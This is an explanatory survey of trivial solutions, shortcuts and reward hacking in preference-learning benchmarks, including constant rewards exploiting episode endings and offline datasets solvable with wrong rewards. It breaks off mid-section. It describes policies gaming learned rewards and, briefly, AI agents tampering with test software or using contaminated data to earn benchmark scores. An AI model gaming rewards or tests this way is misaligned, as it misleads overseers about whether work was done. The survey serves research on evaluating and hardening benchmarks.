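# Trivial Solutions and Reward Hacking in Benchmarks for Preference Learning and Reward Modelling

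## What do these benchmarks measure, and what counts as a trivial solution?

In preference learning, a machine learning system uses people's comparisons to infer what they want. A person picks the better of two answers to a question, or of two short clips of a robot's behaviour. After enough of these choices, a program can predict which of two new answers the person would pick, and a second program can learn to produce answers the person would prefer. Developers use this approach when people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for it. It is one of the standard ways to turn a language model into a chat assistant.

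Researchers compare preference learning and reward modelling methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Several of these benchmarks have trivial solutions, which are ways to score well without learning what the designers wanted to test. For example, a program that has learned nothing about anyone's preferences may score well on one benchmark by always picking the longer answer, and on another by assigning the same reward everywhere.

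### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. One network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour in line with those choices. Another network, the policy, learned to act in the simulation so as to score as highly as it could. People then compared clips of the policy's new behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from their choices.

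The version for language models has the same parts. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers make the reward model by copying the language model, changing its final layer so that it outputs a single number, and training the copy on the labelled pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original language model, called the policy, so that its answers receive higher scores from the reward model.

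A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and any two equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings predict who will win in much the same way, from the difference between the two players' ratings. For clips of behaviour, the score is the sum of the rewards over the steps of the clip.

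Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A model that gives every answer the same score has a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Many tasks also have a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*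 (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) combines it with preference learning. People compare clips from the recordings, so training the reward model and the policy requires no robot or simulator.

### Three places to measure success

The earliest check is on the reward model itself. Researchers hold back some of the preference pairs from training and count how often the model scores the preferred item higher, which random guessing would do about 50% of the time. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives the usual formula for this pairwise accuracy, which is the number of pairs ranked correctly divided by the total number of pairs.

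How good an accuracy score is depends on the pairs being compared. Lambert and colleagues chose pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in one of two programs, so a good reward model should approach 100%. They note that accuracy on older test sets, which record raw human choices, reaches at most 60 to 70% because the annotators disagree with one another. A score of 65% could therefore be close to the best possible on an older test set but poor on theirs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one correct answer among four in most of the benchmark, which lowers the score for guessing to 25% and leaves more room between chance and a strong model's score.

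The trivial solution that threatens pairwise accuracy is to pick the longer answer. If the labellers mostly favoured longer answers, a program that counts words will put most pairs in the right order without judging any of them. Whether this works depends on the dataset. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from people in five countries. Word count picked the preferred answer 50.8% of the time and character count 49.6%, about as often as guessing would.

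Benchmarks can also measure the policy's behaviour. In a simulated task, a programmer has already written a scoring rule, the true reward, which researchers can hide from the learner and then use to grade the final policy. Christiano and colleagues graded policies this way in all of their benchmark tasks. In some experiments, they also replaced the human labeller with a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more true reward. With 700 comparisons from people, their policies nearly matched policies trained directly on the true reward across eight robotics tasks. *B-Pref* (2021) turned this kind of experiment into a standard benchmark, with simulated walking and robotic manipulation tasks.

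These benchmarks can be undermined by trivial rewards, such as zero, constant, random or negated rewards, which carry either no information about the task or misleading information. Shin and colleagues found that on many offline benchmarks, a zero or constant reward produced a policy about as good as the true reward did. A high return on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method learned a good reward.

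No true reward is available for most questions people ask a chatbot, so researchers evaluate the answers instead. A judge, usually another language model, compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. AlpacaFarm, a widely used evaluation, works this way. Lambert and colleagues point out that such comparisons test the reward model only indirectly, because they evaluate only the final trained policy. The corresponding trivial solution is a null model, which gives the same response to every question, written to sway the judge.

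Low error on held-out preference pairs does not guarantee that a policy trained on the learned reward will perform well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which learned rewards first had to show low error on held-out pairs. The researchers then trained policies on those rewards and graded the policies by the true reward. A reward model can rank familiar pairs correctly for the wrong reason, and that reason may no longer produce correct rankings when the policy behaves in new ways.

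### Shortcuts, reward hacking and contamination

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the quality that people were judging. Answer length is a familiar example. Eldagla and colleagues found a much cruder one when they reran the published code for LoRe, a method that fits reward models to individual users. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% once both answers had the same format, matching the general-purpose reward model that LoRe was supposed to improve on. Testing on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem because they had the same formatting difference.

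Reward hacking is a different failure, although shortcuts often lead to it. It happens when a policy raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Christiano and colleagues saw it in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the game, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

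*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking formally. A pair of reward functions, one measured and one true, is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the measured return and lowers the true return. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone has a measured return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a measured return of 0 and a true return of 2. The pair is hackable because switching from the second policy to the first raises the measured return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

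This is a strict standard, because a single pair of policies in the wrong order is enough to make the rewards hackable, whether or not training would ever find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by the result of training, which counts as hacking only when the optimised policy gets less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The two definitions can disagree. If a policy's true reward rises and then falls during training but stays above the base policy's, the rewards are hackable under the first definition, but no reward hacking has occurred under the second.

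A constant reward shows why reward hacking and trivial solutions need separate names. It ranks all policies equally, so it never places a worse policy above a better one, and Skalse and colleagues therefore class it as unhackable with respect to any other reward. A policy trained on it has nothing to exploit. If that policy still scores highly, the score must come from the training data, the simulated environment or the learning algorithm, and the benchmark is flawed because its results can be mistaken for evidence of a learned reward.

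Length can be a trivial solution to a benchmark or a flaw that a policy exploits in a reward model. A benchmark needs better pairs if a word counter can get most of them right. When a reward model has learned to favour longer answers, a policy can exploit it by writing ever longer ones. New test pairs would expose this flaw but would not fix the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) traces hacking to reward models that rely on spurious features, as this one does.

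Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model score well from memory. Unlike a length rule, which anyone can apply, contamination depends on how a particular model was trained, so a benchmark can be valid for one model but not another. To guard against it, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations with real users and checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations.

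Published usage is looser than this. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploiting learned rewards, tampering with the software that runs a test, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to train other models, goes further and includes contamination and substituting a different model. This broad sense suits an audit that only checks whether an agent earned its score honestly, but it is poorly suited to deciding what to repair, because the reward model, the benchmark and the training data each need different repairs.

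### What a trivial baseline proves

A trivial baseline is a trivial solution that researchers run to compare its score with a method's. For example, a preference-learning method might score 90 out of 100 on each of two benchmarks, while a trivial baseline, a policy trained with a constant reward, scores 50 on the first and 88 on the second.

The method scored 40 points more than a constant reward on the first benchmark, but only 2 points more on the second. On the second, it may have recovered people's preferences perfectly and scored 90 rather than 100 because the task is hard to carry out. It may also have learned nothing and had a lucky run. The score therefore does not show whether the method learned anything, and it is not evidence that the method learned nothing.

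Comparisons between methods have the same problem. A rival that scores 87 on the second benchmark does worse than a constant reward, but it may have learned more about the preferences than the method that scored 90. Only 12 points separate the baseline from a perfect score, so small differences in how well each policy trained can decide the ranking.

Those differences can be large. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) ran each algorithm fifteen times with different random seeds on *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks. On one pair of tasks, a preference learner's reward never changed from its random initial values because of a bug, yet some runs reached expert performance while others did no better than random actions. A 2-point gap between a method and a baseline means little unless both have been run often enough to show how much their scores vary.

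A low baseline score rules out only the shortcut that the baseline tests. The 50 on the first benchmark shows that a constant reward does not explain the method's 90, but the extra 40 points could still come from a shortcut that nobody tried. LoRe's 98% would have looked impressive next to random guessing. The baseline therefore has to be a plausible rival. Pairwise accuracy should be compared with a length rule as well as random guessing. A trained policy should be compared with a policy trained on a trivial reward, which can do far better than one that acts at random. A scale like the one in *DERAIL*, where random actions score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, therefore does not show by itself whether a method beats a trivial reward.

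Some leaks help only trained models, so testing a fixed rule will not reveal them. Eldagla and colleagues had to avoid such a leak in a synthetic dataset where the same answers appear in many different pairs. If they had split the data by pair, the same texts would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a trained model could have memorised which answers tend to win. An untrained baseline would not have benefited, so the gap between the two would have widened for a reason unrelated to preferences. They split the data by prompt instead, which kept every answer to a test prompt out of training.

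They also ran a control that does involve training, in which they flipped the label of each pair in their two real datasets with probability one half and refitted the reward. Accuracy dropped to 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on the other, which is good evidence that the original result depended on the labels and was not an artefact of the fitting procedure. However, this control would not have detected LoRe's bug. Random flips would also have broken the link between LoRe's stray brackets and the rejected answers, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even with the bug still in place.

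## How can an agent succeed at a simulated task when its reward is constant?

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward. The simulator ends the episode when the robot falls over. Suppose a researcher replaces the task's reward with a constant 0.693 at every step. The agent can still learn to stay upright, because it stops collecting reward when it falls. The information about balance comes from the rule for ending episodes, which a programmer wrote with the task in mind, and not from the constant reward.

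### How the end of an episode gives away the task

The rules for ending an episode can be quite specific. *PROF* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes the code for reward functions, and its prompt for Hopper lists these rules. For example, an episode ends if the robot's height drops below 0.7, which usually means it has fallen.

An agent that receives a constant reward c at each step and lasts for T steps has a discounted return of

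$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. With c = 0.693 and γ = 0.99, an agent that falls after 20 steps has a return of about 12.6, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps has a return of about 69.3. A reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for higher returns will therefore find policies that stay up. If the constant is −0.693 instead, the two returns are −12.6 and −69.3, and the best policy is to fall as quickly as possible. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps regardless of what the agent does, all policies have the same return and the constant teaches nothing.

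The effect depends on the convention that the agent earns nothing after the episode ends. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that programmers usually set the value after termination to zero to represent a lack of information, but that this zero is not neutral. If all rewards are positive, it is worse than any future the agent could have had, and if all are negative, it is better than any.

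In ordinary reinforcement learning, ending an episode after a fall is often useful because it saves time that the agent would otherwise spend lying on the ground. Some developers also add a constant reward on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to move, includes a fixed positive "survival" reward at each step to discourage early termination.

Success with a constant reward becomes a problem when a benchmark is supposed to test whether a method has learned a reward from people. The documentation for imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, gives two well-known examples. In CartPole, an episode ends when a pole balanced on a cart tips over, so any positive constant reward favours keeping the pole up. In MountainCar, an episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant reward favours reaching the top. A method can solve either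 task by learning only the sign of the reward.

### An untrained reward on Hopper

The best-known demonstration comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy from recordings of an expert instead of comparisons. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular algorithm, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy receives more reward when D is higher, so it learns behavior that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the expert's. The reward is often −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

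In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every step. The reward was therefore always −log(0.5), or 0.693. Without demonstrations or reward learning, the policy scored around 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each situation.

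Following earlier work, Kostrikov and colleagues made imitation harder by keeping only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full recordings. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) gives Hopper's true reward as a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would therefore score about 1,000. With the untrained reward, the agent may have learned to balance but very little about hopping.

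This makes Hopper scores hard to interpret. A GAIL policy may do well there because the discriminator learned what the expert was doing, or simply because the reward was always positive.

### When a positive reward prevents success

A positive reward is a problem when the agent is supposed to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes from the middle back to the start once before it reaches the goal.

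Call the reward for moving from start to middle a, and the reward for moving from middle to goal b. The step backwards earns about zero because the expert never takes it. The expert's return is a + γb, while the looping policy's return is a + γ²a + γ³b. The expert does better only if

$$a < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, b$$

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.02b, so the first step's reward would have to be less than about a fiftieth of the last step's.

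A fully trained discriminator does not produce rewards like that. Moving from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping policy's steps, so D is 1/2. Moving from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping policy's, so D is 2/3. The paper gives the resulting rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms; in natural logarithms, they are 0.693 and 1.099. The base does not affect the inequality, since a is about 63% of b either way. The looping policy's return is about 2.44 and the expert's is 1.78, so the agent earns more by going back and forth than by copying the expert.

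The same thing happened on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

Using log(D) as the reward has the opposite problem. This reward is never positive, so it favours ending the episode early, which is a failure if the agent is meant to stay upright. A third formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. However, Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from an expert, so most rewards are negative early in training and the agent often learns to end the episode.

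Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the time after the episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's recordings and the policy's, and the discriminator gives it a reward like any other state. If that reward were the same constant as everywhere else, an agent that fell after 20 steps would still have a return of 69.3, so falling would not lower its return. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks. They also tried calculating the total reward after the ending directly, with a formula, but found this much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) later built a similar formula into a different imitation algorithm.

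Including an absorbing state can change which reward formula appears best. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, including Hopper, episodes varied in length and longer ones were associated with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on those five tasks. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added an absorbing state, which suggests that the advantage came largely from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

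Even with the absorbing state, the end of an episode still leaks information. According to the imitation library's documentation, the absorbing state only lets different algorithms exploit the ending equally well. For example, if the expert never falls, the policy will learn to stay up even if the discriminator learns little except that the absorbing state is bad.

### Tasks that can end in several ways

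The end of an episode reveals less about the task when it can mean either success or failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five small grid worlds by training policies on constant rewards and on learned ones. Policies trained on the positive constant, 0.693, never succeeded on any task. The table shows how often policies trained on the negative constant and on three learned rewards succeeded.

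| Task | What ends the episode | Constant −0.693 | Learned log(D) | Absorbing state | Learned log(D) − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 25% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors; only red counts | 38% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door; red must come first | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
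| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

On Empty, the agent trained with a constant reward did as well as those trained with learned rewards, so that task cannot distinguish between the rewards. On RedBlueDoors, the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately, which counts as a failure, and the constant-reward agent never succeeded. On GoToDoor, it sometimes succeeded because the nearest door is sometimes red. Its success rate there is 25% in the paper's text, which is what chance would give with four doors, but 38% in the paper's table.

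The absorbing state did worse than the constant reward on GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues say its results on the last three tasks were weak because it treats all endings alike. Opening the red door and opening the wrong door lead to the same absorbing state, so a reward for being in that state cannot favour one over the other.

They recommend log(D) − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward. This reward is zero when an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5, so the policy gains nothing from prolonging or shortening the episode. They also compare the formulas using an idealised discriminator that recognises every expert action. If the reward is R for expert actions and zero for others, and γ is above about 0.62, an agent does better by looping just before the goal than by finishing. Most researchers use values of γ close to 1. If the reward is instead −R for each non-expert action, the agent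 never benefits from looping.

That argument assumes a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the same formula is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily identify the policy's steps. The encouraging results in the table come from only three training runs per method on small grids. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the absorbing-state method, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original.

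### Removing the endings from preference-learning benchmarks

Preference learning is particularly prone to this problem because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons don't determine whether rewards are positive or negative. If two clips each last 25 steps, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both scores by 25 and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. But when episodes can end early, the same addition can lead an agent to prolong episodes it would otherwise have ended. Christiano and colleagues recognised that their comparisons didn't determine what constant to add to the rewards, so they shifted the learned rewards to average zero.

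They also removed all variable-length episodes, because they found that the endings revealed information about the task even when the true reward was hidden. In the robotics tasks, falling over no longer ended the episode. Instead, the true reward included a penalty for it, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle, since a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. In the driving game Enduro, they covered the speedometer too.

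Freire and colleagues took the opposite approach in *DERAIL* and built two tasks to expose the bias. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode reaches its limit of ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An agent trained on a constant positive reward therefore succeeds at EarlyTerm+ and fails at EarlyTerm−, while a constant negative reward has the reverse effect. An algorithm has to do well on both tasks to show that it is not biased in one direction.

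Three published implementations of GAIL failed this test. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would have found GAIL either as good as the expert or worse than random, depending on the implementation.

These were also the two tasks on which a bug left a preference learner with its random initial reward. The learner compared only clips of equal length, and all such clips earn the same reward when every step is worth the same. The comparisons therefore contained no information about whether to end the episode.

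The two tasks belong to a collection called seals. Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020) explain in *seals User Guide* that it also contains "renovated" versions of popular benchmarks, without episode boundaries, on-screen scores or other side channels. These versions also let the agent observe everything the true reward depends on. Otherwise, a method that learns well could still fail for lack of information.

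### Progress in games without an end signal

A constant reward stops working when episodes have a fixed length, but other rewards that ignore the task can still produce good play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games using only a "curiosity" reward, not the game's score. A network predicted what would happen next, and the agent received more reward when the prediction was less accurate.

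The researchers first had to deal with the same leak, since they note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in some games, such as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, so that losing a game was just another event. The best version of their agent still scored higher than random play in 75% of the games.

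In Breakout, breaking more bricks leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict and so give more curiosity reward. Losing all the lives restores the original wall, which the network predicts easily because it has appeared many times before. The agent therefore avoids losing even though it receives no signal that a game has ended. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a task, so seeking new situations often leads to progress.

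Beating random play is a weak test, and the curious agent did worse than random in a few games, including Atlantis and IceHockey. But in some games its scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues also kept resetting their Atari games after the agent lost, although they did not tell the agent. For a preference-learning method on games like these, a curiosity-driven agent would be a more demanding baseline than random actions or a constant reward.

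### Variable-length episodes in recent work

The documentation for the imitation library describes fixed-length evaluation as common but not universal in reward-learning research. For example, *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) fixes episode length in all its tasks except a car race, where the goal is to finish the track as fast as possible.

Other papers still use tasks with informative endings. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) includes CartPole among its test tasks, with episodes that end when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far. The maximum score is 200, and the aim is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, which a constant positive reward encourages. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trains reward models from people's preferences in a delivery game with variable-length episodes. A badly learned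 reward can lead the policy to avoid the end of the game forever, giving it a true return of negative infinity. The researchers therefore use a discount factor of 0.999 to keep the return finite. These examples don't establish how common the practice is.

Endings can also be the main source of supervision. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that learn from a person pressing an emergency stop, which ends the run. In one experiment, the stop triggered whenever a simulated lunar lander descended too quickly near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Avoiding the stop prevented crashes but did not require landing, so the policy could do it without completing the task.

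A rule for ending episodes can exclude good solutions as well as reveal easy ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that resetting a simulated walker whenever its torso drops too low makes learning easier but filters out other ways of moving that would have worked. A benchmark with such a rule partly measures whether the agent moves as the programmer expected.

By default, the imitation library blocks GAIL and preference-learning algorithms from training on variable-length tasks, although users can override this. It makes no such check for behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so cannot exploit the length of an episode. The documentation allows some exceptions, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Staying upright is only a small part of that task, so the information leaked by episode length helps the robot without making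 the task trivial. The documentation still says researchers should disclose the leak prominently.

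## Which offline datasets can be solved with the wrong reward?

A policy trained offline can also succeed with a wrong reward because the recordings may already show the task done well. If every recording shows a robot running, a policy that copies them will run, whatever reward the data contains.

In offline preference learning, the reward model labels every recorded step with a reward, and the policy trains on the labelled data. If the policy does well, its success is attributed to the reward model. Shin and colleagues tested whether this attribution is justified on D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets.

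### Seventeen datasets without their rewards

Shin and colleagues replaced the reward at every step of 17 D4RL datasets, first with zero and then with that dataset's average reward. They trained policies on each version with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm, and graded the policies by the true reward. Each score is an average over three training runs.

They summarised the results with a degradation percentage:

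$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(T - \max(A, Z, N),\, 0\big)}{T - \min(A, Z, N)} \times 100\%$$

T is the score with the true reward, A with the average reward and Z with zero reward. N comes from a column headed "random". The numerator is T minus the best of the three alternatives, and the denominator is T minus the worst. A result of 0% means at least one alternative did as well as the true reward.

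In Maze2D-umaze, the policy pushes a ball through a small maze to a target. The true reward scored 104.4 and the alternatives 56.5, 55.0 and 49.5, so the degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), which the paper gives as 87.3%. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that should run forward as fast as possible, and its "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained policy. On that dataset, the true reward scored 4,096.0, the average reward 3,984.4 and the worst alternative −285.8, so the degradation is 111.6 / 4,381.8, or 2.5%.

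The table shows the five datasets that Shin and colleagues kept, followed by six of the twelve they rejected. Scores are comparable only between datasets for the same task.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Average reward | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random (traffic control) | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
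| Kitchen-complete (robot arm) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Kitchen-mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16.7% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 123.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
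| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

They set the threshold at 20% to leave enough room for a learned reward to improve on a trivial one. They later compared five ways of choosing which clips to ask people about, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. On HalfCheetah-medium, the five methods scored between 94.4 and 103.0. A policy trained on the average reward would score 97.5, so a researcher could not tell from these scores whether any of the five methods had learned anything. On Maze2D-medium, the methods scored between 44.4 and 86.4, and policies trained on either trivial reward would score below 0.

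### When copying the data is enough

AWR trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, but it gives some actions more weight than others. The weight of an action is

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

where R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V is the return the algorithm expects from that situation, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the difference counts. An action that led to more reward than expected gets a weight above 1. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1. AWR then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is behavioural cloning.

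This explains why a reward adds little when all the recordings come from an expert. There are no bad actions to play down, so copying everything is already a good strategy. The clearest example is BEAR, another offline algorithm that Shin and colleagues tested, which scored 11,329 on HalfCheetah-expert with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward. AWR's 0% degradation on that dataset reflects a failure to learn from the data at all, since it scored only 468 with the true reward.

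The reward matters more when the recordings are varied. The Maze2D data shows a ball travelling to one randomly chosen place after another. A policy that copies all of it will wander, so it needs a reward to learn which parts of the recordings lead to the target.

A nonzero constant reward can do better than plain copying. If all recordings last equally long, the constant cancels out of R − V, at least in tasks without randomness. If some recordings end early, a positive constant gives more weight to the long ones, the same effect that lets an agent learn to balance from a constant reward. The Hopper scores fit this explanation, since using the average reward as the constant beat using zero on all five Hopper datasets. On Hopper-random, zero scored 29.1 and the average reward 129.8, slightly more than the true reward. If Shin and colleagues had tested only zero, they would have measured a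 degradation of about 90% on Hopper-random, and it would have looked like one of the best datasets in the collection.

Training several behaviours from the same recordings also makes the reward matter. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in a version of CartPole where every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing all the way round. They trained one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole was in view and spinning in a given direction for about 72 of the 200 steps. The clockwise policy achieved this for 128 steps and the anticlockwise policy for 190. A method that ignored the reward would produce the same policy both times, so it could not have succeeded at both tasks.

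### Weak points in the 20% rule

The table's "random" column scores a policy that picks random actions, not one trained on random rewards. It contains −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five Hopper datasets. A policy trained on random rewards would still learn from the recordings, so its score should change with the dataset. The paper's appendix also compares the trivial rewards with a "purely random policy". The table therefore covers only two trivial rewards. The random policy still affects the percentages, because on Maze2D-medium and Flow-merge it beat both trivial rewards and its score became the one to beat.

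Some of the degradation percentages don't follow from the printed scores. For Kitchen-complete, the true and zero rewards both appear as 0.3, which would give 0% instead of 25%. Rounding could explain this, since 0.33 and 0.25 would both be printed as 0.3. For Kitchen-mixed, the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the degradation should be 0%, but the table has 16.7%, which rounding cannot explain. HalfCheetah-random is borderline because its printed scores give 19.98% and the rule requires more than 20%.

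Three training runs are also few for scores this variable. Shin and colleagues compared labelling methods using both ordinary means and an average that gives the middle run most of the weight. On Kitchen-complete, a method designed to find informative pairs had a mean score of 158.8, compared with 105.0 for a method that chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The weighted averages for the same runs were 102.8 and 138.5, which reversed the order.

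Whether a dataset passes the test can also depend on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, which was recorded during a policy's training, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,935 with the average. CQL, a more conservative offline algorithm, scored 5,603 and 1,145. The degradation is 4.6% for AWR and would be 73% for CQL, so the dataset fails with AWR but passes easily with CQL. Flow-merge passes with AWR but fails with BEAR, whose policy scored 75.9 with the true reward, worse than the 117.0 of random actions.

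These comparisons have to use the raw scores, because the appendix tables for the other algorithms calculate degradation with a different formula from the main one. The appendix formula divides the drop in score from the true reward by the absolute value of the true reward's score, which inflates the result when that score is close to zero. On HalfCheetah-random, the BCQ algorithm scored −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the average reward. The appendix gives a degradation of 133.9%, while the main formula would give about 0.3%.

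### Datasets built to need a reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected new data for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* instead of selecting from D4RL. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes simulated walking and hopping. Most of their datasets contain everything a policy did while it learned a task with the true reward. They stopped recording when the policy succeeded about half the time, although the actual rates ranged from 32% to 78% on Meta-World. The recordings therefore mix early failures with later successes.

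Three other datasets each mix 600 recordings from different policies. In each dataset, 100 recordings show an expert at the task, half of them with the object and goal in other positions. Another 100 show an expert at a different task, and the remaining 400 come from policies that act at random all or half of the time. The researchers also added noise to the actions.

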